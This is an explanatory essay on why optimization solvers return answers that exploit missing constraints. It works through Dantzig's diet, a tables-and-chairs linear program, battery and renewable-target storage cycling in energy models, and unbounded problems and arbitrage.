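# Why optimization solvers exploit incomplete models

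## What a formulation says and what a solver does with it

Mathematical optimization is the study of how to find the best choice that a given set of conditions allows. Refiners use it to blend gasoline, feed companies to mix animal feed, and hospitals to plan radiation therapy. A person first writes the problem in mathematical form, called the *formulation*, and then a piece of software, the *solver*, searches for the best answer to it. The solver has no information about the problem beyond the formulation. If the formulation leaves out a limit, a cost or a goal that people took for granted, the best answer to the written problem can be a very bad answer to the real one, and it is often an answer that the missing piece would have ruled out or ranked lower.

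Linear programming is the branch of optimization in which doubling the amount of something doubles both its cost and its use of any limited resource. "Programming" here is an old word for planning. The American mathematician George Dantzig developed it in 1946 and 1947 while trying to mechanize planning for the US Air Force. He invented the simplex method, which is still a standard way to solve such problems, and a few years later he tried it on himself.

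### Dantzig's diet

In the early 1950s Dantzig went to work for the RAND Corporation, and his doctor told him to lose weight. Dantzig (1990), in *The Diet Problem*, recalled deciding to write his diet as a linear program. The unknowns were the amounts of more than 500 foods. Calories had to stay under 1,500 a day, and the diet had to meet a set of nutritional requirements. He wanted to maximize "the feeling of feeling full" rather than minimize cost, because hunger is what bothers people on a diet. He scored each food by its weight minus the weight of the water in it. He ran the data through RAND's IBM 701 and told his wife Anne to cook whatever it printed, starting that evening.

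The first diet was a bit odd but conceivable, except that it included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig's data source listed vinegar as a weak acid with zero water content. Vinegar is nearly all water and should have scored close to nothing, but with the wrong figure every ounce counted in full, so more vinegar always meant a better score. Dantzig did not record what stopped the total at 500 gallons, though it was most likely the calorie limit. He decided that vinegar was not a food and removed it.

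The next day's diet looked plausible apart from 200 bouillon cubes a day, which nothing in the model limited. Dantzig mixed four cubes in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. He phoned his doctor to ask why the nutritional requirements had no maximum for salt, and the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Nobody had written the requirement down because everybody knew it. Dantzig capped bouillon at three cubes a day. He later described this as the origin of upper bounds on variables in linear programming, and his *Upper Bounds, Secondary Constraints, and Block Triangularity in Linear Programming* (1955) is at least consistent with that.

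The next menu included two pounds of bran a day. Anne doubted that he would make it to the hospital, so Dantzig put an upper bound on bran as well. The menu after that was almost the same, but with two pounds of blackstrap molasses in place of the bran. The two foods apparently have similar nutritional contents, so capping bran alone moved the optimum to the next food with the same profile. Dantzig never corrected the model for molasses. Anne had had enough by then and put him on her own diet, which used some ideas from the printed menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

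Dantzig wrote this down some forty years later, as a comic story. The textbook section *Optimized Diet* gives the first answer as several liters of vinegar, and describes the story as one "whose truth is not entirely out of the question". The exact quantities are hard to trust, but anyone can reproduce the mechanism on a small scale. *Diet and Other Input Models* (Fourer, Gay and Kernighan, 2003) takes eight kinds of precooked dinner, each with a price and a percentage of the daily requirement for each of four vitamins, and computes the cheapest way to meet a week's requirements. The answer is 46⅔ packages of macaroni and cheese for $88.20, which meets every requirement in the model.

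### The parts of a formulation

A smaller problem makes the parts easier to see. A workshop makes tables and chairs. Each table brings a profit of 30 and takes 4 units of wood and 2 hours of labour. Each chair brings 20 and takes 2 units of wood and 3 hours of labour. The workshop has 120 units of wood and 100 hours. Write t for the number of tables and c for the number of chairs, and the formulation is:

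- maximize 30t + 20c (profit)
- subject to 4t + 2c ≤ 120 (wood)
- 2t + 3c ≤ 100 (labour)
- t ≥ 0 and c ≥ 0

The *decision variables* are the quantities to choose, here t and c. The *objective* is the quantity to make as large or as small as possible. A *constraint* is a condition that every acceptable answer must meet. The last line is necessary, even though it may look obvious. *Optimized Diet* points out that without it, a cost-minimizing diet might contain a negative amount of carrot, which would appear to save money. The *feasible set* is the set of all answers that meet every constraint, and an *optimum* is a feasible answer with the best objective value.

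On a graph, the workshop's feasible set is a four-sided region. Its corners, or *vertices*, are the points where two boundary lines cross and all the other constraints hold. The four boundary lines cross at six points, of which four are vertices. The other two are infeasible because 50 tables and no chairs would need 200 units of wood, and 60 chairs and no tables would need 180 hours.

| Tables | Chairs | Wood used | Labour used | Profit |
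|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 0 | 120 | 60 | 900 |
| 0 | 33⅓ | 66⅔ | 100 | 666⅔ |
| 20 | 20 | 120 | 100 | 1,000 |

The best corner is 20 tables and 20 chairs, for a profit of 1,000. One line of algebra proves that no other feasible plan does as well:

30t + 20c = 6.25 × (4t + 2c) + 2.5 × (2t + 3c) ≤ 6.25 × 120 + 2.5 × 100 = 1,000

To reach 1,000, a plan has to use all the wood and all the labour, and only 20 and 20 does both.

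A constraint is *binding* when it holds with no slack at the optimum, so that loosening it could improve the result. Wood and labour are binding here, but the two non-negativity constraints are not. The multipliers 6.25 and 2.5 in the proof are the *shadow prices* of wood and labour. A constraint's shadow price is the change in the best objective value when its limit rises by one unit, and the course notes *Lecture 10* (2022) liken it to a derivative. With 121 units of wood, the optimum moves to 20.375 tables and 19.75 chairs, and profit rises to 1,006.25. With 101 hours of labour instead, profit rises to 1,002.50. Each shadow price holds only over a range, which for wood is a supply of 66⅔ to 200 units. A constraint with slack at the optimum has a shadow price of zero.

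### Why there is an optimum at a corner

Checking four corners was enough for the workshop because at least one corner of the feasible set always gives the highest profit. Plans with equal profit lie on a straight line, and the lines for different profits are parallel. As the line moves toward higher profit, it last touches the feasible set at either a single corner or a whole edge, which has a corner at each end. Each additional table replaces 1.5 chairs along a line of equal profit, 2 chairs along the wood limit, and two thirds of a chair along the labour limit. Since 1.5 lies between 2 and two thirds, the last contact is the point where the wood and labour limits meet.

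The same result holds for any number of variables. With n variables, a vertex is a feasible point at which n independent constraints bind. If an optimal answer is not a vertex, the constraints that bind there leave at least one direction free, and a small step either way along it violates no constraint. Because the objective is linear, if a step one way made it worse, a step the other way would make it better, and the answer would not be optimal. The objective must therefore stay constant along that direction. We can slide along it until another constraint binds, and repeat. Each slide adds an independent binding constraint without changing the objective value, so after at most n slides the answer is a vertex and still optimal. The course notes *LP Formulation and Geometry* use the same slide to prove that vertices exist.

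The slide has to run into a constraint in one direction or the other, and it might not if the feasible set contains an entire straight line, endless both ways. Such a set has no corners. For example, if t ≤ 5 is the only constraint and c can be any number, the largest possible t is 5, and every point with t = 5 attains it, but none of them is a corner. Non-negativity constraints rule this out. The exact theorem, given in the MIT lecture notes *6.251/15.081*, is that if a nonempty feasible set contains no line, then either the objective can improve without limit or some corner is optimal.

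The simplex method, as outlined by Rajgopal (2020), starts at one corner, moves to a neighbouring corner if that one is better, and stops when no neighbour is better. In the workshop, it could start from producing nothing, move to 30 tables for a profit of 900, and then move to 20 tables and 20 chairs. It would stop there because both neighbouring corners are worse.

Corners also explain why computed diets consist of large amounts of a few foods, where a person planning meals would use many out of habit. In a program with 500 foods, at least 500 constraints bind at any corner. If the formulation has only a dozen requirements on calories and nutrients, at least 488 of the binding constraints must each hold a food at zero, which leaves at most a dozen foods on the menu. With four vitamin requirements, the solution could include at most four kinds of precooked dinner, and it included one. Only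 the limits written into the formulation determine how much of each food the diet contains.

### What a solver reports

A solver returns a status along with any numbers. *Optimal* means that it has found a feasible answer and proved that none is better. *Infeasible* means that no answer meets all the constraints. *Unbounded* means that the objective can improve without limit while every constraint holds. The workshop problem would become infeasible if the owner added an order for 40 chairs, since 40 chairs take 120 hours.

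Gurobi's *Optimization Status Codes* lists the verdicts that a widely used commercial solver can return. "Optimal" means optimal within numerical tolerances, "infeasible or unbounded" means the solver has not determined which of the two applies, and other codes cover runs that stopped early for lack of time or memory. JuMP's *Solutions*, a manual page for an open-source modelling tool, distinguishes a proven global optimum from a local one, which is the best of the nearby solutions but may not be the best overall. No code on either list indicates whether the formulation matches the problem the user had in mind, because checking that requires information that is not in the formulation.

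This makes excess constraints much easier to notice than missing ones. Fourer and colleagues tried to improve on the macaroni diet by requiring between 2 and 10 packages of each dinner and limiting sodium and calories. The solver reported that the problem was infeasible. They looked at the last values it had tried, saw that sodium was at its limit and vitamin B2 was below its minimum, and raised the sodium limit from 40,000 to 50,000 milligrams. That gave a mixed diet for $118.06. Too many constraints tend to produce an error like this, and with some solvers JuMP can extract a small group of conflicting constraints. The macaroni formulation had too few constraints, and the solver had returned "optimal solution found". A missing constraint sometimes makes a problem unbounded, which produces a warning, but otherwise the user sees the same message as for a correct formulation.

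Even the formulation that produced the $118.06 diet was incomplete. It didn't require whole packages, so the solver chose 5.36 packages of beef and 9.31 of spaghetti. Rounding both up exceeded the sodium limit. When Fourer and colleagues added the whole-number requirement, the cost rose only to $119.30, but the amounts of three foods changed by about two packages or more.

### The written problem and the intended one

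The *intended problem* is the one people want solved, including the requirements nobody wrote down. Dantzig's intended problem was to find a diet that he could safely eat and stick to. His formulation was a table of numbers about 500 foods. A formulation is *faithful* if it allows the same decisions as the intended problem and ranks them in the same order. Answers that the formulation allows but the intended problem forbids form a *loophole*. Dantzig's formulation had a loophole that included eating 200 bouillon cubes a day. The workshop's formulation is faithful if the owner cares only about profit, has no limits besides wood and labour, and can finish a half-made chair later. In that case, making 20 tables and 20 chairs is optimal for both the formulation and the intended problem.

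A gap between the two is not always a mistake. In 1945 the economist George Stigler worked out a very cheap diet that met the nutritional standards of the time. The blog Conversable Economist quotes his caution that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone". Professional dieticians' low-cost diets cost two or three times as much because they allowed for taste, variety and the prestige of different foods. Stigler left these out on purpose because he wanted to find the cost of nutrition alone, not to recommend a diet.

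Careful practitioners describe the two problems separately in writing. Brown and Rosenthal (2008), in *Optimization Tradecraft*, insist that every model come with a non-mathematical summary of the problem and a verbal description of the formulation, as well as the mathematics. The person who commissioned the model will probably read only the parts in words, and is often the one who knows what is missing. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Linear Programming* also treats a nonsensical optimum as a sign of a mistake in the formulation. But a plausible optimum can come from a faulty formulation too. If the second diet had contained five bouillon cubes a day instead of 200, Dantzig might well have missed the mistake.

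People often describe this behaviour as literal-minded. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, used the word in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) for the magic in folk tales, which "grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". His example was W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as a payment after their son dies in a factory accident. Wiener expected automatic machines to be similarly literal.

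A solver's answer depends only on the written formulation and, where several answers tie for best, on the solver's own method and settings. Suppose two owners submit the workshop formulation, and one of them has promised a customer 24 chairs but forgotten to write it down. The solver returns 20 tables and 20 chairs to both. The owner who made the promise needed 14 tables and 24 chairs, for a profit of 900, and no amount of computing on the submitted formulation could have revealed that.

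The comparison with magic is misleading in one respect, because the holy man in Jacobs's story made the paw to teach people a lesson, and a solver has no such purpose. A solver compares objective values and doesn't look for loopholes. It selected the vinegar because one number in a column was wrong.

Nine clerks solved the first large linear program by hand. They needed only arithmetic, and could have done the whole job without knowing that the columns stood for foods. In the fall of 1947, Jack Laderman of the National Bureau of Standards tested the simplex method on Stigler's diet data, a system of 9 equations in 77 unknowns. He divided the columns among the clerks, eight or nine each, and they worked through them with desk calculators in about 120 working days between them. Their diet cost $39.69 a year, 24 cents less than Stigler's own. According to INFORMS's *Updated Study Shows Baseline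 Annual Diet Costs Less for Women Than Men* (2000), an IBM 701 solved the same problem in 12 minutes in 1953.

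## When a missing constraint changes the answer

Leaving a constraint out of a formulation can ruin the answer or make no difference at all. A short argument about two feasible sets separates the cases. Let F be the set of answers that meet every requirement of the intended problem, and let R be the set that meets the requirements someone wrote down. Every answer in F is also in R, and R usually contains others. The written formulation is then a *relaxation* of the intended problem. Suppose that the objective and the data are right (leaving out a goal is a different fault from leaving out a limit), and that both problems have a best answer. Then:

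1. The reported value is at least as good as the true one. The best answer in F is also in R, so the best value in R can't be worse.
2. If the solver's answer happens to lie in F, it solves the intended problem. Nothing in R has a better value, and F is part of R.
3. If the reported value is strictly better than the true one, every optimum of the relaxation violates a missing constraint. An optimum that met all of them would lie in F, and no answer in F has a value that good.
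4. If the two values are equal, the true optimum is also an optimum of the relaxation, but answers outside F may tie with it. The solver's method then determines which one the user sees.

So when leaving out a constraint improves the reported value, the solver's answer is always one the intended problem forbids. For example, the mixed diet of Fourer and colleagues cost slightly less without the whole-package requirement, and it called for fractions of a package.

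The user normally sees only the reported value, which isn't enough to tell whether a missing constraint would change the answer. Finding out requires checking the answer against that constraint. The check is quick once someone has thought of the constraint, but a constraint that someone had thought of would probably already be in the formulation.

### The workshop with a constraint missing

The workshop's best plan is 20 tables and 20 chairs, for a profit of 1,000. Suppose the owner forgets the labour constraint. Wood is then the only scarce resource, and a chair earns 10 per unit of wood while a table earns only 7.5, so the solver uses all the wood for chairs. Its solution is 60 chairs for a profit of 1,200, but they would take 180 hours of labour and the workshop has only 100. If the owner forgets the wood constraint instead, tables are more profitable because they earn 15 per hour of labour,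 against 6⅔ for chairs. The solution is then 50 tables for a profit of 1,500, but they would take 200 units of wood and the workshop has only 120.

| Formulation | Tables | Chairs | Reported profit | Wood needed (120 available) | Labour needed (100 available) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 20 | 20 | 1,000 | 120 | 100 |
| Labour missing | 0 | 60 | 1,200 | 120 | 180 |
| Wood missing | 50 | 0 | 1,500 | 200 | 100 |
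| Labour missing, at most 40 chairs | 10 | 40 | 1,100 | 120 | 140 |

Each false gain equals the shadow price times the overrun: 80 extra hours of labour at 2.5 give 200, and 80 extra units of wood at 6.25 give 500. In a linear program, the false gain can never exceed this product. The two are equal here because each shadow price holds for the whole overrun and stops holding only where the overrun ends.

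A bigger false gain doesn't necessarily mean more damage. If the owner starts on the 60 chairs, for a predicted profit of 1,200, and notices the problem only when the labour runs out, the workshop has made 33⅓ chairs and earned 666⅔. If the owner starts on the 50 tables, for a predicted profit of 1,500, the wood runs out after 30 tables and the workshop has earned 900.

Now suppose that customers will buy at most 40 chairs. Leaving this limit out of the complete formulation is harmless, because the best plan has only 20 chairs. The same holds in any linear program for a constraint with slack at the optimum. If deleting the chair limit made a better plan available, a mixture of the original plan and a small enough share of the new one would stay under 40 chairs. Because everything is linear, the mixture would also meet the wood and labour limits and earn more than 1,000. The complete formulation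 would then have contained a plan better than its own optimum, which is impossible.

That proof depends on being able to mix in a small amount, so it fails for all-or-nothing choices. Suppose a machine costs 600 and would more than pay for itself, but the owner has only 500 to spend. The best plan is to buy nothing, which leaves the whole 500 unspent. Although the budget constraint has that much slack, removing it changes the best plan to buying the machine.

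Even in a linear program, whether omitting a constraint is harmless depends on the rest of the formulation. The 40-chair limit could be dropped from the complete formulation without changing the answer. When the labour constraint is missing, however, the chair limit binds, and the solver returns 10 tables and 40 chairs for a reported profit of 1,100. This plan needs 140 hours of labour, compared with 180 without the chair limit. The limit therefore halves the overrun and makes the profit more believable, which partly hides the missing labour constraint.

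In the equal-value case, a chair earns 15 instead of 20, so wood earns 7.5 per unit whether it goes into tables or chairs. Without the labour constraint, every plan that uses all the wood earns a profit of 900, from 30 tables (60 hours) to 60 chairs (180 hours). The best profit with the constraint is also 900. The solver therefore reports the right profit, but its plan may be one the workshop can't carry out.

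### Too tight and too loose

A formulation can also be too strict. Suppose the owner enters a labour limit of 80 hours instead of the correct 100. The solver returns 25 tables and 10 chairs for a profit of 950. The workshop can carry out this plan and earn the reported profit, but that is 50 less than the best plan would earn. If the owner enters 120 hours instead, the solver returns 15 tables and 30 chairs for a profit of 1,050, and the workshop runs out of labour before it finishes.

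Any model whose constraints are too loose reports an optimal value at least as good as the intended problem's, so the error looks like a good result. If the constraints are too tight, any plan the model returns still works in the intended problem and achieves the reported value, though a better plan may exist.

Comparing drafts by their reported profit makes the problem worse. If three analysts bring the owner plans worth 950, 1,000 and 1,050, the plan worth 1,050 looks best, but it comes from the model with the missing constraint and can't be carried out. An overly tight constraint can also go unnoticed, and the workshop might give up 50 on every batch for years, though it can still carry out the 950 plan.

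### Optimizing, choosing at random and stopping early

The harm comes from combining a missing constraint with a search for the best answer. In the workshop example, the feasible set without the labour constraint is a triangle with an area of 900, and the part that also meets the labour limit has an area of 633⅓. A plan drawn at random from the triangle would therefore be workable about 70% of the time, although its profit would average only 700. A solver always picks the most profitable plan in the triangle, which exceeds the labour limit.

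A search that stops at "good enough" falls in between. Suppose the owner draws plans at random from the same triangle and accepts the first one whose profit reaches a chosen bar. The chance that the accepted plan meets the labour limit is:

| Bar for profit | Chance that the plan is workable |
|---|---|
| none | 70% |
| 600 | 56% |
| 800 | 35% |
| 900 | 18% |
| anything above 1,000 | 0% |

The percentages depend on the shape of this triangle and might fall faster or slower in another problem, but the zero at the bottom would remain. Once the bar is above the best profit that the intended problem allows, any plan that reaches it must violate a missing constraint. Written rules may therefore work tolerably for people who choose by habit or stop early, but fail when someone gives the same rules to a solver.

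### Batteries that charge and discharge at once

Electricity storage provides real examples, because energy modellers often drop a constraint on purpose. A battery operator buys power when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive. The model has one variable for the battery's charge in each hour and another for its discharge. If the battery loses 10% in each direction, the stored energy rises by 0.9 times the charge and falls by the discharge divided by 0.9.

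A single battery can't charge and discharge at the same moment, so in every hour the charging variable or the discharging variable, or both, must be zero. This requirement isn't linear. Modelers usually write it with a yes-or-no variable for each hour, but a problem with many such variables can take far too long to solve. In *Sufficient A Priori Conditions for the Linear Relaxation*, Prat, Lusby and Pinson (2025) describe a common approach, which is to leave out the requirement and solve the linear relaxation. They call the relaxation *exact* if at least one of its optimal schedules never charges and discharges at once, and *inexact* otherwise.

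Charging and discharging in the same hour increases profit only when the electricity price is negative. If the battery charges 1 megawatt-hour (MWh) and discharges 0.81 MWh, its stored energy doesn't change, since 0.9 × 1 − 0.81 ÷ 0.9 = 0, but 0.19 MWh is lost. At a positive price, the owner has paid for the lost energy, so no optimal schedule includes this cycling. At a price of zero, or at any price if the battery has no losses, the cycling costs nothing, and an equally good schedule without it always exists. But wholesale prices sometimes fall below zero, often when wind and sun supply more power than the grid needs, and buyers are then paid to take power. At −€10 per MWh, losing 0.19 MWh earns the owner €1.90.

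Prat and colleagues prove that when the price is negative and the battery has losses, every optimal schedule of the relaxation charges and discharges the battery at the same time, unless its net charge or net discharge is at its maximum. If the battery is already charging at full power, discharging as well would only reduce the amount it takes in. Whether the schedule cycles therefore depends on whether the battery has room to keep charging at full power for as long as prices stay negative.

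A modeller can check the resulting conditions before solving the model. The relaxation is exact if the battery could charge at full power throughout every run of negative prices without overfilling, starting each run from the lowest level it can reach beforehand. The relaxation is inexact if the battery can fill up in less time than the longest run lasts, except in the unlikely case that some hours of full discharge would bring the battery exactly to its limit.

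Prat and colleagues tested the conditions on 2023 prices from one of Denmark's two price zones, using a 1 MWh battery that loses 10% each way. On 25 March, prices were negative for four hours in a row. A battery with a power limit of 0.6 MW cycled during those hours, but one with a limit of 0.2 MW, which takes more than five hours to fill, did not. The year's longest run of negative prices lasted 32 hours, in July. To avoid cycling during that run, a battery would need a charging limit below about 0.035 MW, so that it took at least 32 hours to fill. Even a battery just under that limit cycled when the schedule also covered the previous 11 hours, which contained another run of negative prices. Most batteries fill much faster, so a modeller who drops the constraint should expect cycling if the data include negative prices.

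In *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Exact Relaxation*, Liu, Li and Guo (2026) show exactly how much the relaxation overstates the result for a battery whose charging and discharging costs may differ. The net cost of cycling one unit is the charging cost plus the round-trip efficiency times the discharging cost, with sales counted as negative costs. The relaxation overstates the result only in periods when this net cost is negative and the battery has spare power capacity. For a given path of stored energy, the overstatement in each period is the gain per unit times the amount the battery has room to cycle.

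The worked example has five periods. In period 3, charging costs $2.50 per MWh, discharging earns $5, and the round-trip efficiency is 0.9025, so each MWh cycled earns about $2.01. The relaxation cycles 3.15 MWh in that period and gives a total profit of $35.59. The true best profit is $30.49, so this is 17% too high. The relaxed schedule also cycles in period 5, but the gain per unit there is exactly zero, so removing that cycling leaves the profit unchanged.

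Deleting the impossible part of the schedule doesn't fully repair it, because a missing constraint can also distort decisions that don't violate it. Removing the cycling in period 3 and keeping the rest of the relaxed schedule gives a profit of $29.25, which is $1.24 less than the best real schedule earns. The relaxed schedule cycles in period 3 and buys power in period 5, when it costs more. The best real schedule charges at full power in period 3.

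### Renewable targets that count wasted power

Cycling can also be worthwhile when the model's inputs include no negative prices. Governments set targets for the renewable share of electricity, and planning models include these targets as constraints when minimizing the cost of building and running a power system. Kittel and Schill (2022) found in *Renewable energy targets and unintended storage cycling* that common ways of writing these constraints make it worthwhile to waste power.

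In an hour when demand is 100 MWh and the wind and solar plants could produce more, they normally generate 100 MWh and the surplus goes unused, which the industry calls *curtailment*. Suppose the system also has a storage plant that can take in 10 MWh an hour and returns 80% of it. The wind and solar plants can then generate 102 MWh, sending 92 to customers and 10 into storage, which returns 8 to customers in the same hour. Customers still receive 100 MWh, and the other 2 MWh are lost. The model counts the lost power as renewable generation, so wasting it helps meet the target at a lower cost than building another wind farm.

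Everything depends on how the target treats storage losses. Write G for renewable generation over the year, D for demand, L for storage losses and φ for the target share. Kittel and Schill compare three versions:

- G ≥ φD, which ignores the losses
- G ≥ φD + φL, which makes renewables cover their share of the losses
- G ≥ φD + L, which makes renewables cover all of the losses

Wasting one more MWh of surplus wind power raises both G and L by one. This brings the model 1 MWh closer to the target if the constraint leaves out losses, 1 − φ closer if renewables must cover their share of losses, and no closer if they must cover all losses. With a target of 80%, 1 − φ is 0.2, so under proportionate coverage the model has to waste five MWh to gain one. This is why Kittel and Schill found the most cycling with proportionate coverage, even though it is the stricter of the two versions that allow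 cycling.

Losses are never negative, so every plan that meets the strictest version also meets the other two, which makes them relaxations of it. The minimum cost in the looser versions can therefore only be equal or lower, and in Kittel and Schill's tests it was lower.

Cycling was a widespread problem that the research literature had apparently not described before. Kittel and Schill listed 21 established European energy models and asked developers or other modellers whether it had occurred in them. Respondents reported cycling in 15, including PyPSA, PLEXOS and Kittel and Schill's own DIETER. Kittel and Schill could not find out about the other six. They don't claim that cycling affected any particular published result from these models.

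To measure the distortion, they used a simplified model of the German power sector with a target of 80%. It could build solar, wind, coal and gas plants, and storage similar to pumped hydro. Compared with the version in which renewables cover all losses:

- Carbon dioxide emissions were 25% higher when the target ignored losses and 6% higher with proportionate coverage, because coal plants ran more.
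- The model built less wind power, slightly more solar and less energy storage capacity. When the target ignored losses, it also built more coal capacity.
- Storage plants charged and discharged more over the year. About 96% of the unintended use took place within a single hour, and the rest involved charging in one hour and discharging in another.

Electricity prices also changed. The model's hourly price is the shadow price of the constraint that supply must equal demand, and a shadow price depends on all the other constraints. Under the strictest target, a storage plant that loses a MWh bears the cost of replacing it with renewable power. The version that ignores losses omits this cost, and proportionate coverage includes only part of it. The cycling happened in low-price hours, when there was surplus power to waste.

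Cycling accounts for only part of the 25%, because a target that ignores losses is also easier to meet. Kittel and Schill (2021) separated the two effects in a supplement to the preprint of the same study. They lowered the strictest version's target to 77%, which gave it the same renewable share as the version that ignored losses, and compared the two. The easier target caused slightly more than half of the extra coal power, and cycling caused the rest. Cycling was the main reason curtailment fell.

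More efficient storage increased cycling, even though it wastes less power per cycle. Efficient storage is more useful, so the model built more of it and had more capacity to cycle with. Cycling disappeared only at an efficiency of 100%, when there are no losses to exploit. Cycling also grew quickly with the renewable target. Below a renewable share of 40%, the model built no storage, so there was no cycling.

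### What the repairs cost

Kittel and Schill recommend the strictest version, which requires renewables to cover all storage losses. This is tighter than most real targets, which usually define the share relative to total demand or generation. In their model, a strict target of 80% overshot slightly, giving a share of 81.16% by the usual definition. A modeller who needs exactly 80% can lower the strict target to 79.3%, but finding that number takes repeated runs, which have to be redone for every new set of assumptions.

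An alternative is to restore the dropped constraint with yes-or-no variables, which work well for a single battery facing known prices. Prat and colleagues show that only the hours with negative prices need them, which was four of the 24 hours on 25 March 2023. Liu and colleagues solve the relaxation first. If the solution contains profitable cycling, they add the variables only in periods where cycling could be profitable. Their example needed one variable instead of five.

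In a model with a renewable target, the same repair may leave most of the problem in place. The model could charge a storage plant in one hour and discharge it in the next, and still turn surplus power into losses that count toward the target. Kittel and Schill expect much of the cycling to shift in this way, which would make it harder to detect, but they didn't test this. Banning simultaneous charging and discharging doesn't remove the gain from wasting power, but the strict target does.

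Other repairs change the problem more. Some linear formulations prevent simultaneous charging and discharging but also exclude many legitimate schedules, and Prat and colleagues note that the results can be very conservative when the battery is inefficient. A cap or a price on carbon emissions removes the reason to waste renewable power, as long as using storage costs something, but it leads to a different mix of power plants, so modelers can't use it to study what a renewable target would do.

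A fee on each MWh that passes through storage is simple to add. With a renewable target, the fee has to be well above real operating costs to make cycling unprofitable, but without a target a small fee can be enough. *Reducing energy system model distortions from unintended storage cycling through variable costs* (Parzen, Kittel and colleagues, 2022) studied a fully renewable German system with hydrogen storage and no renewable target. When running the plants and the storage costs nothing, wasting surplus power through cycling costs the same as curtailing it. Cycling in the solver's answers overstated the use of storage by up to 23%, while the choice of what to build hardly changed. At the solver's default accuracy, a fee of €1 per MWh removed nearly all of the distortion. With looser accuracy settings the fee had to be €100, because the solver stops once it is close enough to the optimum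 and can leave in cycling when removing it would save little.

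## Problems with no best answer

When the workshop's owner forgot the labour limit, the solver still returned a plan because the wood limit capped production at 60 chairs. If the owner forgets the wood limit as well, production has no limit. Adding one more table to any plan would raise the profit by 30, so no plan is best and the solver returns an "unbounded" warning.

### Directions that improve forever

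A linear program in general form is to maximize p·x subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0. Here x lists the amounts of each activity, p the profit per unit of each, and b the limits. Each row of A gives the amount of one resource that a unit of each activity uses. The program is unbounded exactly when both of these exist:

- a feasible point x₀
- a direction d with Ad ≤ 0, d ≥ 0 and p·d > 0

Each step adds the direction d to the plan. Because Ad ≤ 0, a step doesn't increase the total use of any resource, and because d ≥ 0, no activity becomes negative. The plan after s steps, x₀ + sd, is still feasible, since A(x₀ + sd) = Ax₀ + sAd ≤ b. Its profit is p·x₀ + s(p·d), which eventually exceeds any given amount because p·d > 0. (If p·d were zero, the steps would leave profit unchanged.) A problem with an endless feasible set can still have a best answer. If the owner minimized costs with no limits on production,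 for example, the best plan would be to make nothing.

With both workshop limits gone, A has no rows left, and any direction that adds tables or chairs qualifies. The direction "one more table" earns 30 a step and uses no resource included in the formulation, so the formulation must be missing whatever limits tables in real life. Restoring either limit makes the problem bounded, because tables and chairs both need wood and labour. But restoring only one gives a false optimum of 60 chairs or 50 tables, depending on which, so the warning can disappear while the formulation is still incomplete.

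### Why no prices can prove a ceiling

The shadow prices of wood and labour showed that the workshop could earn at most 1,000. Finding the prices that give the lowest ceiling on profit is itself a linear program, called the *dual*. Its variables y are non-negative prices, one for each limit. At these prices, the resources used in each product must be worth at least the profit on it. Any prices that meet these conditions give a ceiling on profit, because p·x ≤ y·(Ax) ≤ y·b. The dual finds the lowest ceiling by minimizing b·y, the total value of the available resources.

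An unbounded direction makes the dual infeasible. If suitable prices existed, the same argument would give p·d ≤ y·(Ad) ≤ 0, but p·d is positive. *Linear optimization*, a guide from the solver company MOSEK, uses Farkas' lemma to show the converse, that such a direction must exist if no suitable prices do. Anyone with the direction and a feasible plan can therefore check the solver's conclusion that the problem is unbounded with a few multiplications.

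### Buying wood to resell it

Now suppose both limits are in place and the owner can also trade wood, buying at 7 and selling at 6. An extra unit is worth 6.25 to the workshop, so neither trade pays and the best plan is still 20 tables and 20 chairs. But the owner types 5 for the buying price. With u units bought and v units sold, the formulation is:

- maximize 30t + 20c − 5u + 6v
- subject to 4t + 2c + v ≤ 120 + u (wood)
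- 2t + 3c ≤ 100 (labour)
- t, c, u, v ≥ 0

Buying one unit of wood and selling it adds 1 to each side of the wood constraint, uses no labour and earns 1. In the model, the owner can repeat this forever. No price of wood satisfies the dual, because it would have to be at most 5, or buying more would be profitable, and at least 6, or selling more would be profitable.

The direction contains no tables, chairs or labour, which narrows the search to the wood trade but doesn't show which part of it is wrong. The buying price could be mistyped, or the prices could be right and the model could be missing a limit on the merchant's stock. GAMS's *Dealing with Models that are Unbounded* (2020) gives a similar example with two linked variables, one bringing in revenue and the other adding cost. The solver flagged only the cost variable, although the mistake could have been in either.

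McCarl's *Fixing Misbehaving Models* (2013) describes this kind of loop in a planning model used by farmers, who entered the wage at which they could sell their family's labour. If that wage was above the cost of hired labour, and the model allowed unlimited hiring, the model's plan was to hire workers and resell their time at a profit.

### Must an unbounded model be wrong?

The encyclopedia entry *Unbounded optimal solution* (Gass and Harris, 2001) states that if the model of a real problem is unbounded, its formulation must be incorrect. According to FICO's *Unboundedness* (2021), the usual causes are missing constraints, coefficients with the wrong sign, and maximizing where the user meant to minimize. The entry's claim is hard to dispute when applied to plans, since nobody can buy infinite wood, but the direction in which a model is unbounded is sometimes a real opportunity.

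*Arbitrage* is a set of trades or bets that can't lose money and might make some. *Automatic Repair of Convex Optimization Problems* (Barratt, Angeris and Boyd, 2020) tests for it with a linear program that chooses how much to place on each available bet. The program maximizes the sum of the returns over all outcomes, with the constraint that no outcome brings a loss. Nothing limits the size of the bets, so doubling any winning combination doubles the gain. The optimum is therefore either zero or infinite, and a solver result of "unbounded" correctly indicates that arbitrage exists.

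Barratt and colleagues give the example of a horse race with three bets and five outcomes. Staking $0.71, $0.62 and $0.33 on the bets breaks even in two outcomes, to within rounding, and gains $0.82, $0.36 or $0.23 in the others. A bookmaker would want to remove this opportunity while changing the odds as little as possible. Their method, which finds an approximate answer, lowered nine of the fifteen returns by 2 to 9 cents per dollar bet.

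*Convex Optimization Over Risk-Neutral Probabilities* (2020) uses a similar program for investments, and its dual also has a natural meaning. The program is bounded only if some set of probabilities for future prices makes every investment no better than fair. If no such probabilities exist, an investor can guarantee a return of any size by investing enough.

Real prices contain such directions, or come close. In *Optimal semi-static hedging in illiquid markets*, Pennanen and Rakwongwan (2020) used quotes for S&P 500 stock index options from one afternoon in March 2017. They found an arbitrage when they assumed that a trader could buy and sell the index at no cost. Their model still had a finite optimum because each quote applied only to a limited quantity. The arbitrage disappeared when they included a 0.1% cost for trading the index, so in this case the direction depended on omitting that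 cost.

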